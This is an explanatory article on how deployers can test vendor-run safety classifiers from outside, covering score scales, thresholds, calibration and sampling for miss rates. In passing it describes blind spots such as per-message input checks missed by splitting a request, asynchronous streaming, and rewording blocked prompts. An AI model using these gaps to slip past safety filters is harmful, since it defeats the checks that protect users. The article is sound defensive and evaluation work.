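# Can deployers verify the opaque vendor safety classifiers they rely on?

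## What a vendor safety classifier is and what its buyer can see

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores text, images or the actions of an AI agent as harmful or acceptable under a policy. Companies that offer chatbots, writing tools or AI agents use safety classifiers to screen what users send and what the AI system sends back. A company can train its own classifier, but many rely on a vendor that runs one on its own servers and offers access for a fee or, as OpenAI does with its moderation service, for free. Vendors market these products as "moderation", "content filters" or "guardrails". A guardrail usually bundles several filters, including a safety classifier.

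The deployer, or buyer, is the organisation that puts the classifier into its own product. It normally has black-box access, which means it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training data or code. The deployer still answers to its own users for what the classifier lets through or wrongly blocks, so it has good reason to want evidence of how the classifier behaves. It has to gather most of that evidence without access to the classifier's internals.

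### The path of a message

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a typical process. Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models. When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the service checks the text against every policy the bank has switched on. If it finds a violation, the customer receives a refusal that the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer from the language model. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, and the service checks that too. If the reply fails, the service either replaces it with another prepared message or removes only the sensitive details, such as an account number. If the reply passes, the customer receives it unchanged.

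Deployers control much of what happens after a classifier detects a violation. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes two modes for Model Armor, Google's screening service. One logs a violation and lets the message through. The other also returns a verdict to block, but the application that called Model Armor has to carry out the block. OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a model's reply, but the model writes that reply regardless of the scores. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions. Two deployers can therefore use the same classifier but protect their users differently, if one blocks flagged messages and the other only logs them.

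Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so it matters when the classifier checks the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each stretch of text until the service has checked it, which adds some delay. In the asynchronous mode, AWS sends the text at once and checks it in the background, so a user may read harmful sentences before the filter cuts off the rest. OpenAI's scores for a streamed reply arrive only when the whole reply is complete, so a deployer that streams the text without waiting has already shown it to the user.

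The vendor's rules also determine which parts of a conversation the classifier reads. Microsoft says the standard checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on Azure, its cloud platform, read the latest user message. If someone spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages, the input check may therefore never receive the whole request at once, though the check on the reply can still catch the result. When an AI agent calls an outside program, known as a tool, OpenAI's moderation covers what the model sends to the tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description. If OpenAI's moderation step fails, the response contains an error message instead of scores, and the deployer's own software must then block the unchecked message or let it through.

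### Scores, labels and thresholds

A score is the number that the classifier returns for an input, and a threshold is the score above which the deployer acts. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, includes the full response for one frame of a war film. The response has a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 harm categories, plus one overall flag for the image. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. A deployer can use OpenAI's flags or set its own threshold on the scores. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, this frame would also count as graphic violence.

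A classifier's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable items it flags. Lowering the threshold on a score such as OpenAI's reduces misses but adds false alarms. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a classifier, since one that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of classifiers that handle several media at once, found that a high safety score can come from overly cautious or indiscriminate flagging.

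Whether a block is a false alarm depends on whose policy applies. Microsoft publishes detailed definitions of Azure's severity levels for violence, which rate historical references to genocide as medium severity even when the text does not endorse it. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* says that Azure blocks text of medium severity and above by default. A deployer that builds a history tutor on those defaults should expect blocked lessons, and would count each block as an error even though the classifier applied Microsoft's policy correctly.

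The scales measure different things. OpenAI describes its score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Azure's levels, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, indicate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity. Amazon returns word labels instead of a number, as shown in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, the technical definition of its response. Calibration, meaning how closely a score matches the actual frequency of harm, is a separate question.

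| Product | What it returns | What the scale measures | What the deployer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | An overall flag; a flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Confidence | Any threshold on the scores, in its own software |
| Microsoft Azure | Safe, low, medium or high in four main categories, and whether the filter blocked the text; the standalone service can return levels 0 to 7 for text | Severity | The level at which the filter acts; whether it blocks or only annotates |
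| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | None, low, medium or high in six categories, and the action taken | Confidence | Filter strength, separately for prompts and replies; whether it blocks or only detects |
| Google Cloud filters for Gemini models | A label and a score from 0 to 1 for probability, and another pair for severity, in four categories | Both, separately | A threshold for each category; through the programming interface, whether severity counts |

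A "High" filter setting can mean opposite things on different platforms. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks everything that the classifier considers harmful with low, medium or high confidence. On Azure, a "High" threshold blocks only the most severe content, and Google's "High" is also at the permissive end of the scale. Microsoft's documentation labels Azure's "Low" threshold the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive, but it also describes "Low" as flagging everything from low severity upwards, which means "Low" blocks the most. An engineer who relied on those labels to tighten the filter would loosen it instead.

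Defaults differ just as much. For models that customers rent through Azure's serverless service, Microsoft filters text of medium severity or higher and images of low severity or higher. Google leaves the adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers them safe enough for most uses without the filters. A deployer that keeps the default settings may therefore have a working classifier on Azure but only a few fixed protections, such as those for child safety, on Google's platform.

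### What stays hidden

The interface leaves out most of what an engineer would need to predict the classifier's behaviour. Vendors keep the weights on their own servers and describe the training data in general terms. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions public internet text, material from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic examples. That is too general for a deployer, such as a children's homework helper or a forum for emergency nurses, to work out whether the data included anything like its own traffic.

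Labelling rules are the instructions that people, or other models, followed when deciding which training examples were harmful. Microsoft's severity definitions include example sentences for each level, so a deployer can at least compare them with its own policy, but OpenAI gives each category only a sentence or two. Its "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. A shop that trains its staff to recognise shoplifting has to guess whether its material falls into that category.

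The default threshold may be hidden too. OpenAI's information sheet gives summary performance figures for each category, but it does not state the score at which a category's flag switches on, or the miss rate and false-alarm rate at that score. Users can estimate the threshold from responses. If the flags in the war-film example follow from simple cut-offs on the scores, the cut-off for violence is no higher than 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.377. A deployer could narrow these ranges by testing more inputs. On Amazon's service, the deployer knows which confidence labels its filter blocks, but not how the model arrives at "medium" instead of "low", and can choose from only three working settings per category.

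The buyer also cannot adapt the model to its own traffic. OpenAI's product page for the model, *omni-moderation*, lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as unsupported.

Deployers can see much more of an open-weight guard model, because its developer publishes the weights and they can download it and run it on their own machines. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Taiwan, lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as examples. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, and classifies text under a policy that the deployer writes. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Deployers can read and edit these policies,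 which no customer of the hosted moderation endpoint can do with its policy.

A deployer that keeps its own copy of the weights also knows that the model has not changed since the last test, because nobody else can replace the file. It can rerun an old input and examine the model's internal activity, and it can test as many messages as its hardware allows, with no vendor rate limit. In return, it has to supply the computing and staff time and accept slower answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when quick answers matter less than high-quality labels with an explanation.

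Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a good classifier. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested open models on a collection drawn from four datasets of harmful content. The best, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, caught 83.97% of the harmful items and missed about 16%. Larger models, including Llama Guard and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, missed up to 75%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the policies the models applied rather than in their skill, and a deployer with the weights can investigate the cause. But even with the weights, a deployer usually can't see the training data.

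### A million messages a day

To convert a classifier's error rates into numbers of messages, a deployer also needs the prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose a deployer handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 acceptable messages.

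| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 900 out of 20,880, or about 4.3%. In general, with prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The precision is low because harmful messages are rare, not because the classifier is unusually poor. With the same error rates, precision would be about 31% if 1% of the messages were harmful, and 97.8% on a test set in which half the items were harmful. A buyer who sees a high precision figure should therefore ask what share of the test items were harmful before expecting similar precision in use.

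The share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly is even less informative. In the example it is 98%, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

Precision limits how the deployer can use a flag. If the deployer blocks every flagged message, it stops 900 harmful ones a day but also 19,980 acceptable ones. If it sends the flags to human reviewers at a minute each, the reviews take 348 hours a day, the work of about 44 people on eight-hour shifts. It could instead raise the threshold and accept more misses, or use the classifier only to choose which messages go to a slower, more careful check.

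False alarms are also easier for the deployer to find than missed harmful messages. The deployer has all 20,880 flagged messages in its log, and a person who read a few hundred of them would soon see that most are harmless. The 100 missed messages are among 979,120 unflagged ones, or roughly one in 9,800. Some will come to light through complaints or news reports. A deployer that reads a few hundred unflagged messages will most likely find no harmful ones, but that would not show that the classifier misses nothing.

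### Four claims inside "we verified it"

When a deployer reports that it has verified its classifier, it may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

Accuracy is the claim that the classifier has particular error rates on this deployer's traffic at this threshold, which are 10% and 2% in the example. A benchmark result for the same classifier supports this claim only to the extent that the benchmark resembles the deployer's messages and uses the same threshold. The figure of 98% correct labels does not establish these error rates.

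A deployer that tested a classifier in March and relies on the result in June needs persistence, meaning that the classifier still behaves as it did when tested. This may not hold if the vendor changes the classifier in the meantime. AWS, for example, updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails automatically. A persistent classifier can still be a poor one, for instance if it misses the same half of all harmful messages for a year.

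Coverage concerns inputs unlike those in the test. Some come with new products and new users, and a test on English text is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform after a launch in another country. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's text classifiers in eight languages and warns that results in others may vary. Chinese is one of the eight, but *TWGuard* notes that earlier evaluations generally measured performance across a whole language, while reliable moderation in Taiwan may depend on local expressions and controversies. Other unfamiliar inputs come from people trying to get past the filter. Someone whose message was blocked can reword it and try again, and a sample of last month's traffic won't include the new wording.

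The independence claim is that the classifier fails on different inputs from the deployer's other safeguards, such as a second classifier or the language model's own refusals. Suppose the deployer in the example adds a second classifier that also misses 10% of harmful messages, and blocks whatever either one flags. If the two err independently, about 10 of the 1,000 harmful messages get past both. If they miss the same messages, all 100 still get through and the second classifier adds no protection. The second classifier's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the deployer can't tell them apart by testing each classifier's accuracy separately.

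A deployer can have good evidence for one claim about a classifier while another claim fails. For example, a discussion forum might use OpenAI's moderation endpoint to keep out hate speech. It labels a large sample of its own text posts and finds the classifier's error rates acceptable. It also uses a fixed, dated version of the model so that results don't shift when OpenAI releases a new one. If the forum later lets members post pictures, its evidence of accuracy and persistence on text won't show whether the classifier detects hate speech in pictures.

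OpenAI's hate category works only on text. The guide states that the endpoint returns a score of 0 in text-only categories when a picture has no accompanying text, but in the war-film response these categories have small positive scores, such as 0.002 for threatening harassment. Either score looks like a clean result. The only sign that the classifier never assessed the picture for hate is a separate field, which lists the kinds of input each score applies to and is empty for these categories. A forum that stores the scores but discards that field will record hateful pictures as safe.

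Coverage has therefore failed, even though the classifier is unchanged and its error rates on text are still what the forum measured. If the forum's backup is a list of banned words, independence fails too, because a word list can't process images either. Repeating the original test every week would not reveal either failure, because the sample contains only text posts.

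## What a score means when the vendor's calibration is hidden

A deployer that receives a score of 0.90 for a message may take it to mean that the message has a 90% chance of being harmful. That reading is correct only if the classifier is calibrated on the deployer's traffic. Calibration means that among all messages with a score of *s*, a share *s* is harmful:

P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*, for every *s*

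If a classifier is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 messages that it scores at 0.90 will be harmful. What counts as harmful depends on the policy, so a classifier can be calibrated under its vendor's policy but not under the deployer's.

Calibration is different from both accuracy and ranking ability. Accuracy is the share of messages that end up on the right side of a threshold. Ranking ability is how well the scores place harmful messages above acceptable ones. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

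Suppose a classifier gives every harmful message a score of 0.30 and every acceptable message 0.20. Its AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups perfectly. Yet it is badly calibrated, because 100% of the messages at 0.30 are harmful, not 30%. A deployer that assumed a cut-off of 0.5 would flag nothing. Conversely, if 0.1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that scores every message 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter.

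Real classifiers can also rank well and be poorly calibrated. Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested it on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. It ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but a tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being toxic.

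### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts labelled messages into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of messages that are actually harmful. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*h*ᵦ − *s*ᵦ|

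Here *n*ᵦ is the number of messages in bin *b*, *N* is the total, *h*ᵦ is the harmful share in the bin and *s*ᵦ is its average score. Take 1,000 labelled messages in three bins:

| Score range | Messages | Average score | Harmful | Harmful share | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 700 | 0.10 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
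| 0.67 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.146. The scores are too high in every bin, but the ECE would be the same if they were too low by the same amounts.

Because the ECE is an average, it can also be low when the errors that matter most to a deployer are large. If 99% of messages fall in a low-score bin with a gap of 0.001, and the other 1% fall in a high-score bin with a gap of 0.80, the ECE is only about 0.9%, even though the high scores the deployer acts on are mostly wrong.

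Many studies use a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that compares the model's confidence in its chosen label, "safe" or "unsafe", with how often that label is right. A score of 0.10 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe", so it goes into the same bin as a score of 0.90. In the example, the top and bottom rows merge into 800 messages with an average confidence of 90%. The classifier labels 746 of them (93%) correctly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to about 3 points, even though 40% of the high-scoring messages are harmless. A buyer that wants to know what a high score means therefore needs the harmful share among high-scoring messages, not just an ECE.

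### Perspective's half-toxic dataset

Researchers have read Perspective's scores in incompatible ways. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of toxic output from language models, treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) treats it as the share of users who would judge the text toxic, so a score of 0.8 means about 80% of them. But *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings and found more benign comments than toxic ones in every score band, including the highest.

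Jigsaw's calibration method explains at least part of the conflict. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. A score of 0.90 therefore corresponds to a 90% chance of toxicity in a collection with the same split. On most platforms toxic comments are far rarer, so the same score corresponds to a much lower chance.

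Jigsaw plans to shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, but other vendors' scores have the same problem, because any vendor has to choose a mix of harmful and acceptable examples when it calibrates a score.

### Correcting a score for real prevalence

A deployer can convert the score to a probability for its own traffic if it knows what share of messages is harmful, both in the vendor's calibration data and in that traffic. For example, if messages scoring 0.90 in a balanced dataset are harmful nine times out of ten, there are nine harmful messages at that score for each acceptable one. If only 1% of the deployer's traffic is harmful, it has 99 acceptable messages for each harmful one, while the dataset had one. At a score of 0.90, the deployer should therefore expect nine harmful messages for every 99 acceptable ones, which is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

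Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. For a message with score *s* in traffic with prevalence *p*:

odds of harm = [P(*s* | harmful) / P(*s* | acceptable)] × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The bracket, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common the score is among harmful messages than among acceptable ones. In a balanced dataset *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the odds there equal the likelihood ratio. If the score is calibrated on that dataset, those odds are also *s*/(1 − *s*). Substituting this for the bracket gives:

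true odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

| Score calibrated on a half-harmful dataset | Chance of harm at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

A message must score 0.99 to have an even chance of being harmful when 1% of messages are harmful, and 0.999 when 0.1% are.

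The correction assumes that the mix of messages within each class is the same in the deployer's traffic as in the vendor's dataset. Harmful messages may be rarer in the deployer's traffic, but they must be of the same kinds and in the same proportions. The same applies to acceptable messages. Otherwise the likelihood ratio changes and the formula gives the wrong answer.

A forum for emergency nurses would probably break this assumption. Its acceptable messages describe overdoses and wounds, so more of them will score high. Suppose that in the vendor's dataset 9% of harmful messages and 1% of acceptable ones scored about 0.90, a ratio of nine to one. If 3% of acceptable messages on the forum score about 0.90, the ratio falls to three to one. At 1% prevalence, a message with that score then has about a 3% chance of being harmful, but the formula gives 8%. Attackers can also break the assumption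 by rewording harmful requests until the classifier gives them low scores. The formula then understates the chance that a low-scoring message is harmful.

Policy differences also affect what a score means. In the study by Vidgen and colleagues, five annotators read the same 1,000 tweets, but the number each marked as toxic ranged from 12 to 103. The formula would turn a score of 0.7 into the observed 20% if about a tenth of all the tweets were toxic. But stricter or looser annotators would also have changed that 20%, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

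### OpenAI's description of its scores

The deployer can't apply the correction without knowing the mix on which the vendor calibrated. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement for its current moderation model, described the scores as calibrated. It said they more accurately represented the probability that content violates the relevant policies, and would be "significantly more consistent" across future models. In its current guide, OpenAI calls the score the model's confidence and says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

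Both descriptions could be true, since OpenAI could calibrate each new model on its own data while the scores of particular messages still changed enough to make a customer's threshold unsuitable. But neither gives the share of unsafe content in OpenAI's calibration data or a calibration error. The launch announcement's results from a test in 40 languages measure how well the model ranks unsafe examples above safe ones, not how well its scores are calibrated.

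The missing prevalence makes a large difference. If the vendor calibrated at prevalence *p*₀ instead of one half, the deployer has to divide the corrected odds by *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). For a deployer with 1% harmful traffic, a score of 0.90 then means:

- about 8% if half of the vendor's calibration data was harmful
- 45% if a tenth was harmful
- 90% if 1% was harmful, as in the deployer's own traffic

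All three vendors could truthfully describe their scores as calibrated.

### Calibration of open guard models

Researchers have measured calibration mostly on open-weight guard models, whose probabilities they can read directly. Such a model typically answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before answering, it computes a number for each possible next word, and the tester converts the numbers for these two words into probabilities that add up to one.

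*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets and treated an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on AI responses, from MD-Judge. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with a confidence of 90% to 100%.

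An accurate classifier could still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety measures, WildGuard had the study's best F1 score, 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught. The models also favored one label even with no content to judge. Given only a space, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, while the cautious version of Nvidia's Aegis guard put it at 29.4%.

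These averages are a poor guide to the error a deployer would see. The first Llama Guard's ECE on prompts ranged from 9.0% on one dataset to 68.1% on another. Harmful items made up about 13% of one prompt dataset and all of two others, so none of the sets resembled traffic in which one message in a thousand is harmful. The models are also old.

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, an open model from Alibaba, had an ECE of about 2% to 9% on standard tests of prompts and responses. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset its ECE was 4.5%, compared with 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 in the earlier study. The two groups may have prepared the data differently, but the improvement looks real.

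Qwen3Guard's calibration didn't carry over to unfamiliar formats. When Pham and colleagues gave the model records of AI agents using tools, its expected calibration error rose to 49%. On two tests that required it to apply a policy supplied with the input, the error was 41% and 40%. All six public guard models in the study exceeded 30% on at least one of these three tests, including models built for agents or custom policies. Part of the failure was in detection, since Qwen3Guard's F1 score on the agent records was below 10%. A deployer that extends a chatbot filter to an AI agent should therefore not assume that the scores still mean what they did for the chatbot.

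Neither study reports calibration figures for commercial systems. Liu and colleagues left out moderation services such as Perspective and OpenAI's because their scores could not be read directly as probabilities. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as guards but couldn't calculate an ECE, because the services did not supply the probabilities behind the answers. The first obstacle is less serious, because anyone with labelled messages can compare a numerical score with the observed frequency of harm, whatever the vendor intended the score to mean. If the two differ, the tester can use the comparison to convert scores into probabilities.

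### Recalibration by the buyer

A deployer can convert the vendor's scores into probabilities of harm by labelling a sample of its own traffic under its own policy and fitting a curve to the scores and labels. It doesn't need the vendor's weights or calibration data. It also doesn't need to know in advance how much of its traffic is harmful, because the labelled sample already reflects that.

The simplest methods work with log-odds, which for a score *s* are the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*). Log-odds are zero at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. Temperature scaling divides them by a single number *T*, which the deployer chooses to fit the labels best. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps when the model is overconfident. With *T* = 2, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

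Temperature scaling can't correct for prevalence, however. No positive *T* moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, but a score of 0.90 from a balanced dataset has to fall to 0.083 at 1% prevalence. That correction subtracts about 4.6 from the log-odds instead of dividing them. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, can do both:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −4.6, it reproduces the prevalence correction exactly. If the classifier is also overconfident, the fitted *a* will usually be below 1.

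Isotonic fitting assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. Suppose 20 of 100 messages with scores around 0.6 are harmful, but only 10 of 100 with scores around 0.7. The method merges the two groups and assigns 15% to both. The resulting stepped curve can follow an irregular classifier, but fitting it takes more labels than fitting only one or two parameters.

Vidgen and colleagues demonstrated this on Perspective, a service they couldn't inspect. They drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of its scores, so that the rare high scores were well represented. Five people labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label. They fitted both a stepped isotonic curve and a smooth curve, and the two gave similar results. The smooth curve's uncertainty was greatest between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most.

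To check the curve, they fitted it on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not), so lower is better. The curve reduced it from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of that gain probably came from lowering inflated scores, because high scores were far more common in this sample than in ordinary traffic and few of the tweets were toxic. The improvement on ordinary traffic would be smaller.

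A deployer can draw extra messages from the high-score bands without distorting the curve, as long as it chooses randomly within each band. But if it chooses messages by label, for example by collecting 500 harmful and 500 acceptable ones, it will distort the curve and recreate Perspective's problem, because its new scores will apply only to traffic that is half harmful.

The source of the labels matters even for the simplest method. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on 100 examples from the same collection as one of their tests, which reduced the first Llama Guard's ECE on prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%. A temperature fitted on a different dataset reduced it only to 26.0%. For MD-Judge, fitting on that different dataset raised the average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%.

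Recalibration also can't improve the ranking. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that Perspective scored a profanity 0.21 when it was written without spaces and 0.93 when it was written with them. Any curve that preserves the order of the scores will still rate the version without spaces as safer. Vidgen and colleagues also tested an academic hate-speech classifier, for which no score corresponded to more than a 40% chance of hate. A deployer that wanted to be 90% sure before blocking automatically could never do so with that classifier. If the vendor replaces the model, the deployer has to check the curve again.

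### When the service returns only a flag or a level

Some services return no number. If a service returns only a flag, the deployer can still estimate the probability of harm among flagged messages and among unflagged ones. For the deployer with a million messages a day, these were about 4.3% and 0.01%. With Amazon's four confidence labels, a deployer could estimate four such probabilities. Each set of estimates is in effect a very coarse calibration curve, which the deployer can measure without knowing how the vendor sets its levels.

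The deployer loses the ability to tell messages apart within a level. Suppose its reviewers can read 2,000 of the 20,880 flagged messages a day. With only a flag, they have to pick at random and will find about 86 of the 900 harmful messages that the classifier caught. With a score that ranks well, they could start with the highest scores and find many more. The deployer also can move the threshold only to settings that the vendor offers.

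Even rounding can discard useful information. If a service returned scores to one decimal place, 0.99 and 0.999 would both appear as 1.0. But if the scores were calibrated on a dataset that was half harmful, and only 0.1% of the content being classified is harmful, a score of 0.99 means a 9% chance of harm and 0.999 means a 50% chance.

Azure's levels measure severity, not certainty, but the deployer can still measure how often messages at each level violate its own policy.

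### Whether a buyer needs calibrated scores

A deployer that applies one rule, such as blocking every message that scores above a fixed threshold, doesn't need calibrated scores. If recalibration preserves the order of the scores, the threshold's value changes but the same messages fall above it. The deployer does need to know the miss rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has provided this kind of information for a model that detects damaging edits. In its engineering note *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a threshold of 0.148 catches about 91% of damaging edits and filters out about 74% of all edits. An editor who uses that threshold knows how many edits to review and how much damage to expect among them, without knowing whether a score of 0.148 means a 14.8% chance of damage.

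Error rates also carry over to new settings more easily than probabilities do, because they don't depend on prevalence as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

But a deployer that knows the error rates at only one threshold can't tell whether that threshold is a sensible choice. Suppose it considers letting a harmful message through 20 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. It should then block any message whose chance of harm is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the scores were calibrated on a dataset that was half harmful, the threshold should be 0.83 when 1% of the deployer's messages are harmful, and 0.98 when 0.1% are. The deployer could reach the same answer by measuring error rates at many thresholds and comparing them with the 20-to-1 weighting, but that amounts to gathering the data for a calibration curve.

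Calibrated scores matter more when a deployer treats different scores differently, for example by blocking the clearest cases and sending the uncertain ones to people. Pham and colleagues trained their own guard model with and without a step that penalised unwarranted confidence. When confidence determined which cases went to people, the version trained with this step handled 73% to 78% of cases automatically on the three unfamiliar tests, compared with 34% to 42% for the version trained without it. The second version was more accurate on the cases it handled, but a deployer using it would need far more reviewers.

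Estimating the total amount of harm also requires probabilities. In the study by Vidgen and colleagues, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 and ten with a score above 0.7, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 multiplied the apparent abuse by five. Adding up calibrated probabilities avoids choosing a threshold. Fifty tweets that each have a 20% chance of being toxic count as about ten toxic tweets. Adding up Perspective's raw scores instead would have greatly overstated the abuse.

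## How a buyer can estimate errors by testing from outside

A deployer can count a classifier's errors without seeing inside it. It sends messages whose correct labels it knows, records which ones the classifier flags and compares the two lists. Black-box access is therefore enough to establish accuracy, provided that four premises hold:

1. The test messages represent the deployer's traffic.
2. Their labels are right.
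3. They include enough harmful messages.
4. The classifier treats test messages like ordinary ones.

The first three premises depend on how the deployer designs the test. The fourth depends partly on the vendor, which may run a different version in production from the one the deployer tested.

Random sampling from the deployer's own traffic is the safest way to meet the first premise. Collecting harmful examples from the classifier's past flags is easier, but the classifier caught all of those messages, so its miss rate would appear to be zero. User complaints can include messages the classifier missed, but people report only what they notice and care about. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of harmful content and confirmed user reports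 at the image-sharing site Pinterest.

### Why misses cost more to measure than false alarms

A deployer can estimate the false-alarm rate closely with about a day of reading. In the example of a million messages a day, the classifier flags 20,880 messages, of which 900 are harmful. A reviewer who reads 400 randomly chosen flagged messages should find about 17 harmful ones and 383 acceptable ones. Applied to all the flagged messages, that proportion gives about 19,990 false alarms, or 2.0% of all acceptable messages, with a 95% range of 1.95% to 2.03%. The deployer doesn't know exactly how many acceptable messages it received, but harmful ones are so rare that this uncertainty barely affects the estimate.

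The 979,120 unflagged messages include the 100 misses, so random review finds roughly one miss per 9,800 labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) sets a target of estimating such a small share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. Meeting it takes about 96 observed misses, or about 940,000 labels here. At a minute per label, one reviewer would need nearly 2,000 eight-hour days.

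A small sample with no harmful messages is weak evidence that a classifier rarely misses them. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged messages and finds nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the unflagged traffic could still be harmful. At 1%, the classifier would miss about 9,800 harmful messages and catch 900, a miss rate of 92%. Even if the reviewer read 3,000 messages and found nothing harmful, the miss rate could still be as high as 52%.

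A high share of correct labels can hide this problem. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million news comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

### How many harmful cases are enough

Once a deployer has a set of harmful messages, the number of misses among them follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses does. This assumes that the messages are independent. If the classifier misses a share *m̂* of *n* messages, the textbook 95% interval for the true miss rate is:

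*m̂* ± 1.96 × √[*m̂*(1 − *m̂*) / *n*]

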